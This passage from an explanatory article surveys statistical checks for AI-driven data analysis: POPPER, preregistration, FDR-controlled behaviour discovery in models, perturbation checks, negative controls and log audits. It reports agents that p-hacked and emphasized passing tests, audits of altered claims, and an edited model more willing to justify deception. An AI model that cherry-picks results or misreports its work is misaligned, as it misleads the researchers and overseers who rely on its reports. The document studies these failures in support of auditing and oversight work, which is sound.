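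### How well POPPER works

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on hypotheses from published research in six fields and on two sets of hypotheses about which genes regulate an immune protein, one set for interleukin-2 and one for interferon-gamma. They shuffled the columns of the data to create false hypotheses. Each cell below gives the results for the published research, interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma, in that order.

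| Version | False hypotheses accepted | True hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10%, 8%, 9% | 64%, 58%, 59% |
| Without the relevance check | 13%, 34%, 30% | 61%, 90%, 72% |
| With an older method of combining p-values | 31%, 26%, 17% | 74%, 80%, 65% |
| An ordinary coding agent | 8%, 0%, 0% | 38%, 1%, 2% |

POPPER kept its false positive rate close to the 10% target and missed about four in ten true hypotheses. Nine computational biologists who did the same task for interleukin-2 had similar error rates but took nearly ten times as long.

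These results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 23% of the false hypotheses from published research and 78% of those about interleukin-2. The mathematics was the same, but the guarantee holds only if the agents calculate valid p-values and choose relevant tests.

Relevance is the harder requirement, as the second test in the example shows. ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 pathway are both active in immune cells, so they could rise and fall together across tissues even if neither regulated the other. Refuting "no correlation" would then not refute "no regulation". Shuffling the columns destroys such indirect links, so the error rates measured on shuffled data may be too low for real data. The proof also assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data they test, which is doubtful for public datasets that many papers discuss.

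A positive result from POPPER multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by about six or seven. That is useful when the hypothesis already has an even chance of being true, but if only one in 100 candidates is true, more than 90% of the hypotheses POPPER accepts will be false. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the error rate for each hypothesis does not limit the false discovery rate, and they suggest a further correction when testing many hypotheses.

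### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistration protects a clinical trial because the data don't exist when the researchers commit to an analysis. With existing data, an analyst can secretly try many versions of an analysis and then preregister the one that worked, and an AI analyst can do this in minutes.

The same weakness affects studies that use a language model to label texts, where changing the prompt can produce a false result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to restore the missing commitment:

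1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Preregister all of them, along with precise rules for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the release of the first eligible model.
4. Run the analysis on that model and report the result.

Nobody can tune a prompt against a model that has not been released. The method works only if a prompt that misleads one model often fails to mislead the next, so the researchers tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and the true share was presumably zero. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in each of 100 food diaries had fewer calories, and the second day should have had fewer about half the time. The researchers counted a "hack" whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as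 AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

The next model blocked 17 of 23 hacks in the first task (74%) and 32 of 44 in the second (73%). Thomas and colleagues also preregistered the experiment, as they recommend, in March 2026. They then ran it on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards, which blocked six of seven hacks.

The diary results are weaker evidence than they look. A model guessing at random on the 100 diaries would score at least 53% about 31% of the time, so many of the hacks may have been random fluctuations, which would usually disappear on any new model. Thomas and colleagues note that significance at the 0.05 level requires 59%, which only two of their diary results reached. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about prompts that strongly mislead a model.

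Even at face value, more than a quarter of the hacks survived, so this method reduces false positives but does not hold them to a chosen rate. It seems to miss few additional real effects. When the researchers built real differences into the diary data, repeating the analysis with the next model confirmed them about as often as repeating it with the same model. The wait for the next release is also short, with a median of about ten days.

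A dishonest researcher could preregister many prompts and report only the one that worked. Registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or by eventually publishing every entry. Preregistering for the next model also has a more basic limit, because a new model produces new labels but does not change existing data. A regression on NHANES, a health survey, gives the same result whichever model writes the code, so a researcher could still choose the survey years with the most favorable results.

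### Searching AI models for unwanted behaviour

Developers also use automated searches to learn how their own models behave. An agent queries a model and reports patterns, for example that the model gives longer recipes in French than in English. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five existing search methods on text and image models. Between about 40% and nearly 100% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method.

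They then tested each reported pattern on new queries, converted the p-values into e-values and applied e-BH, the e-value counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg. With K hypotheses and a target FDR of α, e-BH reports the k hypotheses with the largest e-values if each e-value is at least K/(kα). For 20 hypotheses and a target of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 200, while five discoveries need at least 40 each. Unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, e-BH controls the FDR however the tests depend on one another. It brought the average FDR down to about the 10% target, but cut true discoveries by 36% on average.

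Some of that loss arises because e-BH needs a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. A search that allows for 100 and tests 20 has to meet a standard five times as strict as necessary. Madras and colleagues developed a method, DISCO, that uses the number actually tested. To keep lucky results from influencing that number, DISCO restricts what the agent sees when it chooses the next hypothesis. The agent sees only which broad range each running e-value falls in, not the model's answers. The guarantee depends on this restriction, as it does in Lock Before Reveal. Some runs used a variant that shows the agent more but has a weaker guarantee.

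The table gives the average number of patterns per search. A pattern counts as confirmed if it was significant at 0.05 in 100 new queries.

| Method | Text: reported | Text: confirmed | Images: reported | Images: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about itself | 7.5 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Investigator agent | 7.5 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
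| Step-by-step search, maximum fixed in advance | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because both methods test hypotheses in small batches and differ mainly in how they count them. DISCO found over 60% more confirmed patterns, and almost none of its reports were false.

Statistical error control does not make a vague hypothesis testable. In searches for when an image model draws mostly right-handed people, e-BH left an estimated FDR of up to 29%, well above the target. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were too loosely worded to test properly. They also warn that a pattern may hold only for the kind of prompt that revealed it. The behaviours they looked for, such as the colours of cats and the use of hedging words, were mostly harmless, whereas a model might hide a dangerous behaviour or show it only rarely.

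Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, looked for more worrying changes by comparing models before and after a modification. One language model described how the two versions differed, based on 20 pairs of answers. A second used that description to score held-out answers without being told which version had written them. The researchers kept the descriptions that separated the two versions significantly after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%.

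After Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in one model, it drifted into unrelated talk of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one edit concerned Albania's capital. It also became more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard yes-or-no test had shown almost no change. They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions based on questions about personality and values passed, which suggests the method does not readily invent differences. But about 10 of 50 passed when the prompts asked the model to complete factual text, where the modified model was vaguer and less accurate.

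A description can pass even if some of its claims are false, because one accurate claim can be enough to tell the versions apart. The method can also miss rare failures, as Pope and colleagues acknowledge. If a modified model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 responses, a sample of 20 has a 98% chance of containing none for the first model to describe.

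## Checks and disclosures before an AI assistant reports a discovery

An error budget limits false positives that arise by chance. An AI assistant can stay within that budget and still report a data artifact or overstate a weak result, so it needs to run other checks before it reports a discovery and tell the reader what it did.

### Running the agent on damaged data

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Zachary Rewolinski, Bin Yu and colleagues test an agent by running it many times on altered versions of the same data. The agent receives a dataset and a yes-or-no question, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. It answers on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

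Some of the alterations should make no difference to a competent analyst. The researchers add irrelevant columns, replace the column names with labels such as "feature1", swap the names between columns, or begin the question by saying the answer is surely yes or surely no. Another alteration shuffles each column separately, which turns the file into null data.

The researchers ran OpenAI's Codex 100 times on each of 11 datasets and another 100 times on shuffled copies, with the harmless alterations in both sets of runs. They then applied two checks:

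- A dataset passes the Yes check if the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50.
- It passes the Overlap check if the answers on real and shuffled data are clearly different. If f and g are the distributions of the two sets of answers, the overlap is ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx, which runs from 0 (no answers in common) to 1 (identical distributions). The researchers set the limit at 0.2.

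An agent that reports the same finding on real and shuffled data fails the Overlap check, however confident it sounds.

Five of the 11 datasets passed both checks, but every dataset produced a positive answer in at least one run. A user who ran the agent only once could therefore have received a reported discovery from any of them.

The six failures are less alarming than they sound, because in five of those datasets the agent's average answer was no, so a positive answer would have been unrepresentative. The sixth dataset, about class sizes in Californian schools, had an average answer of yes (55.8) but failed the Overlap check with an overlap of 0.28. A dataset on mortgage lending had a lower average, 53.5, but passed because its overlap was 0.10. With a limit of 0.3, both would have passed.

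Rewolinski and colleagues read the runs in which the agent found strong relationships in shuffled data. In some, the agent had misunderstood statistical significance. In others, it had tried several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value.

An agent's judgment of an analysis's reliability does not replace these checks. A second agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 similar analyses would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual shares on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

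The checks show whether an agent responds consistently to a pattern in the data, but the pattern can be an artifact. Shuffling the columns would remove MaxMind's false spike in Kansas along with every other pattern, so an agent that reported the spike would pass both checks. A very weak relationship can also pass. When the researchers compared the real data with simulated data in which the variables explained 1% of the variation in the outcome, the referee and mortgage datasets no longer passed, because the agent tended to answer yes even to a relationship that weak.

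### Negative controls

Negative controls can catch some faults that shuffling the data would remove. The analyst leaves the data intact and repeats the main analysis on something that cannot show a real effect. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020) notes that researchers have mainly used such controls to detect bias, although newer methods can also remove some of it.

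A good negative control must have no causal link to the thing under study but be open to the same bias, as Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them*. Suppose a study finds that people who had a flu vaccine are less likely to die that winter. Injuries from falls would be a reasonable control. The vaccine cannot prevent falls, but frail people may be both less likely to get vaccinated and more likely to fall. If vaccinated people also have fewer falls, some of the apparent protection against death probably comes from differences in who gets vaccinated.

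Researchers often use negative controls without explaining them. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which 43.5% did not say what kind of bias the control was meant to detect. Only 4.3% explained why they expected the control to share the bias of the main analysis.

A clean result on a negative control does not prove that the main finding is free of bias, because the control may be too rare to show anything, or two biases may cancel out. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's pitfalls, points out that a control can also show a false association because of a fault that does not affect the main result.

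With dozens of controls, an analyst can estimate how far bias typically moves a result. The analyst fits a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, to the results for the controls, allowing for their sampling error. If SE is the standard error of the main estimate, the calibrated z-statistic is

z = (estimate − μ) / √(SE² + σ²)

This calibration reduces false positives but also misses more real effects. It works only if the controls have biases like those in the main analysis.

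### Predicting the hospital instead of the disease

The analyst can also check for traces of how people collected the data. To do this, the analyst trains a model to predict the source of each record, such as its hospital or laboratory batch, from the variables that supposedly predict the disease. If the model succeeds, those variables contain information about the source. *Cross-linking breast tumor transcriptomic states and tissue histology* describes such a test on groups of genes in breast tumours. The *Protocol* of the International Milk Composition Consortium, which pools data from four studies of breast milk, includes one as a routine quality check.

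A hospital's signature in its images can be hard to see by eye. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* reports that a model can identify with high accuracy which hospital submitted an image of tumour tissue. Part of the signature may come from staining or scanning, and part from real differences between the hospitals' patients. Successfully predicting the hospital is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove there is a fault.

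A source's signature distorts a finding only if the outcome also varies between sources, which the analyst can check by predicting the outcome from the source alone. *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* reports this check for models that detect the two conditions from brain scans. The ADHD model was 67.4% accurate, while a model given only the scan site reached 66.0%. The paper calls the accuracy with scans "much higher", but the difference is 1.4 points, so most of the ADHD model's accuracy could have come from identifying the site. The gap was wider for autism, at 64.3% with scans and 55.0% with the site alone.

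### Making agents try to break their own findings

Fa and Culjak want attempts at refutation to become the main job of any agent that analyses existing data. In software, every failed test rules out a wrong program, but trying another model on the same data usually doesn't rule out any explanation of the world. Ruling one out requires new measurements that can distinguish between competing explanations.

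Mathematics, like software, allows automatic checking. As Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) explains, an agent can write a proof in the formal language Lean and have a computer verify it, but most sciences have no such checker.

Fa and Culjak propose treating a result as incomplete until it comes with the best available attempt to refute it. The agent has to suggest other explanations, such as a measurement fault or an arbitrary analytic choice, and run tests that the finding should fail if one of them is correct. Researchers have always known they should do this, but each extra check took time away from writing the next paper. An agent can run the checks using almost none of the researchers' time, so they now have less excuse for leaving them out.

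An agent can also run checks without seriously testing its finding, as most agents in *Into the Unknown* did when they checked their own work. Harsher instructions don't solve this, since Balani and Panda's "brutally critical" model doubted real effects as well as false ones. A better approach is to write down, before each check, which result would count against the finding.

Fa and Culjak may be too optimistic that the problem will be short-lived. They expect that agents controlling automated laboratories will be able to run the missing experiments themselves, but the A-Lab already ran its own experiments, and chemists still disagree about what it made.

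### Auditing the execution log

A finished report may not show which checks an agent ran or how it chose its results, so someone has to examine the execution log. Luo and colleagues' auditor was right 74% of the time when it had logs and code. *DiscoveryAgent* describes a research system that saves its full state after every step, and reports much better results for audit agents that search those records.

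The test used 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars, 25 of which had been altered, for instance by inflating an effect or deleting a caveat. The test was repeated with five different selections of claims. An audit agent running on GPT-5.6-Sol identified the altered claims with an average F1 score of 96.5%, or about two mistakes per 50 claims. F1 combines the share of altered claims that the agent caught with the share of flagged claims that had actually been altered.

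Without the saved records, the same auditor scored 26.8%. Flagging every claim would have scored 67%, so the auditor must have missed most of the alterations.

The test covers only one kind of error, because each altered claim contradicted the records. If the agent had analysed a faulty dataset and reported the result accurately, the report would match the records, and the test does not cover that kind of error. The developers say the score does not measure scientific correctness.

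They also ran a small study in which eight participants had an hour to find errors in an AI-written paper containing 36 planted ones. The four with an audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, and the four with only the paper and code found 0.25. Even with the agent, participants missed about nine in ten on average. The results don't separate the benefit of the saved records from the benefit of AI help, because the second group had no access to the records and was not allowed to use any AI tools. Giving that group an ordinary coding agent might have closed much of the gap.

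Audits also found problems in real projects. DiscoveryAgent had reported that "relay genes", which respond to many other genes and influence many others, are especially likely to be suitable drug targets. When an audit agent repeated the analysis and allowed for how much scientists already knew about each gene, most of that evidence weakened. Another audit showed that the system had treated all genes whose names begin with "CD" as one family, which makes no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. The biologist who directed the project also found that the system often ran many tests and emphasized the ones that passed, when it should have presented the work as exploratory.

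### A worked example

Suppose a health study has blood tests and depression questionnaires from 24,000 adults at 12 clinics, and a user asks an AI assistant which blood measurements are associated with depression. Before the search starts, the software seals the records of four clinics, 8,000 patients in total, for testing the results. Sealing whole clinics makes the test stricter than sealing random patients would, because a fault at one clinic cannot then affect both the search and the test.

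Among the 16,000 patients at the other eight clinics, the assistant finds that depression is more common in the quarter with the least zinc in their blood (12%) than in the rest (9%), with a p-value of 0.0000002.

The assistant first counts every analysis it has tried. According to the log, it tested 200 blood measurements under three definitions of depression, then ran 40 variations on the most promising results, for 640 tests in all. The user confirms that nobody has run earlier sessions on these data. The zinc result's p-value is well below 0.00008, the Bonferroni threshold for 640 tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

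Then the assistant traces the data back to the clinics. A model can predict from the blood measurements alone which patients came from two of the clinics. According to the laboratory records, this is because those clinics used tubes with rubber stoppers that added zinc to the samples, so none of their 4,000 patients fell into the low-zinc quarter. Staff there also read the depression questions aloud, and only 7% of their patients reported depression.

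To see how much the differences between clinics matter, the assistant shuffles the depression answers among patients of the same clinic. This breaks any link between a patient's zinc and depression but preserves those differences. A gap of 1.2 percentage points remains, and it must come from the clinics.

When the assistant drops the two clinics, the rates are 12% and 10%. The gap is now 2 percentage points, and its p-value of 0.001 no longer passes the threshold for 640 tests.

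For negative controls, the assistant picks 30 outcomes that zinc cannot cause but poverty might, such as being burgled or having to move house. It chooses outcomes about as common as depression so that the gaps are comparable. People with low zinc report these more often too, by 0.5 points on average, and the bias varies between outcomes with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap in depression has a standard error of 0.61, so the calibrated statistic is

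z = (2.0 − 0.5) / √(0.61² + 0.5²) = 1.9

That gives a p-value of about 0.06. The assistant could also calculate an m-value to see whether the gap depends on unusual analytic choices.

The assistant now uses the sealed data for the first time. It commits to a single analysis, with the same cut-off for low zinc, and confirms from the laboratory records that the four sealed clinics used ordinary tubes. In those clinics, 11.4% of people with low zinc report depression, compared with 10.1% of the rest. The gap is 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 2.9. The interval includes both zero and the 2-point gap from the search, so the test neither confirms the link nor rules it out.

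The last step is to look for a second dataset from another source, since all 12 clinics belong to one study and may share its faults. A result can fail badly on data from elsewhere. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* describes a model trained to detect breast cancer in blood samples from one hospital and then tested on samples from two others. The model classified only 41% of the test samples correctly. It recognized all 100 patients with cancer but also gave a positive result for 146 of the 149 people without it.

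For zinc, a study would need about 24,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.3 points. The assistant finds no open dataset that large with both measurements, but it finds a national biobank that has them and accepts applications.

### A poor report and a good one

A poor report of this work might read:

> People with low blood zinc are a third more likely to have depression (12% against 9%, p = 0.0000002). The result remains significant after correction for multiple testing. Zinc is important for brain signalling, so supplements could be a cheap way to improve mental health.

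Both percentages and the p-value are correct, and the result passed the correction. The report is misleading because it covers only the first step and omits everything that weakened the finding. Its last sentence also turns an association into medical advice.

A better report would be longer:

> People with low blood zinc may report depression slightly more often, but this is unconfirmed. In a test on four clinics not included in the search, the gap was 1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 2.9), which is inconclusive. Zinc was the strongest of 640 results in a search of eight other clinics. The first estimate was 3 points. It fell to 2 after we excluded two clinics whose sample tubes added zinc to the blood, and was then not statistically significant after we corrected for 640 tests. Low zinc was also associated with burglary and moving house, so poverty may explain part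 of the gap. These data cannot show whether zinc affects depression, and they do not support taking supplements. A study of about 24,000 people could test the link. We attach the full list of results, the code and the log.

The better report gives the status of the claim first because many readers read no further. It also does not state that zinc has no link with depression, because an inconclusive test cannot establish that.

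### Who should do the checking

Developers are in the best position to enforce the steps that an agent might skip. They can make the software log every analysis, keep count across sessions and seal the test data before the search begins. The user or whoever collected the data usually knows about problems that developers cannot know about, such as two clinics buying the wrong tubes. Only the user can say whether someone ran the search ten times on another computer.

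Journals can demand evidence that the checks took place. Fa and Culjak suggest that publishers require a runnable copy of each analysis and encourage reviewers to use an AI agent to try to disprove the main claim. Google DeepMind also wants reviewers to be able to use agents, starting with tasks such as finding errors, and notes that organizations often ban them but that reviewers use them secretly. For authors, it mentions "Human-AI Interaction Cards", short records of the prompts and outputs behind a paper's main ideas.

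These checks and disclosures take time and money. Rewolinski and colleagues used 200 runs per question for the perturbation checks alone. Their results suggest that five runs are enough for most questions, but the three most ambiguous datasets needed far more, and users most need the check when a result is ambiguous.

Experiments are a tighter constraint. Google DeepMind argues that agents have made ideas easy to produce, but testing them is still slow, partly because cells take time to grow and reactions take time to finish. It wants governments to open up existing laboratories and pay for automated ones. It also wants wider access to agents, which Google makes, and this would leave more ideas waiting to be tested.

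A survey of 637 scientists supports the idea of a shortage. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report in *AI in Science* that AI saves these scientists an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spend on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection.

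Checking AI output already takes up part of the time AI saves. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking the output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Hall cautions that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The answers are the scientists' own estimates and cover all uses of AI, not just data mining.

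Usage records suggest that scientists leave many of ChatGPT's answers unchallenged, at least within the chat. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, they asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. The scientists may have checked other answers elsewhere, and many requests, such as polishing a paragraph, need little checking.

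### Sharing leads without calling them discoveries

Heavy checking can screen out true findings. The link between zinc and depression in the example might be real, but a rule requiring confirmation first would have stopped the assistant from reporting it. Bots and colleagues warn that a flawed negative control can lead researchers to abandon a study that would have been useful. Google DeepMind adds that agents tuned for caution can come to favour what is safe and already known.

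It also describes a case in which untested suggestions proved useful. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates, and Google's Co-Scientist agent chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's three blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to compare a person with an agent, and the account comes from Google, which built the agent. Still, the suggestions could not be confirmed until someone was willing to test them.

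An assistant can use checks to decide how to label a result rather than whether to report it, so checks need not suppress such leads. Patel and colleagues published the failures alongside the successes in their atlas of NHANES associations, and Google DeepMind describes the best candidates from its search agent as "leads, not final results". Bots and colleagues ask researchers who abandon a study because of a negative control to publish their reasoning, so that others can challenge it.

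A scientist who already has more leads than they can test gains little from another hundred marked "unconfirmed". A lead is more useful if it comes with an estimate of how likely it is to be real, the result that would refute it, and the cost of testing it. Laboratories could then test the most promising leads first and keep the rest on file.
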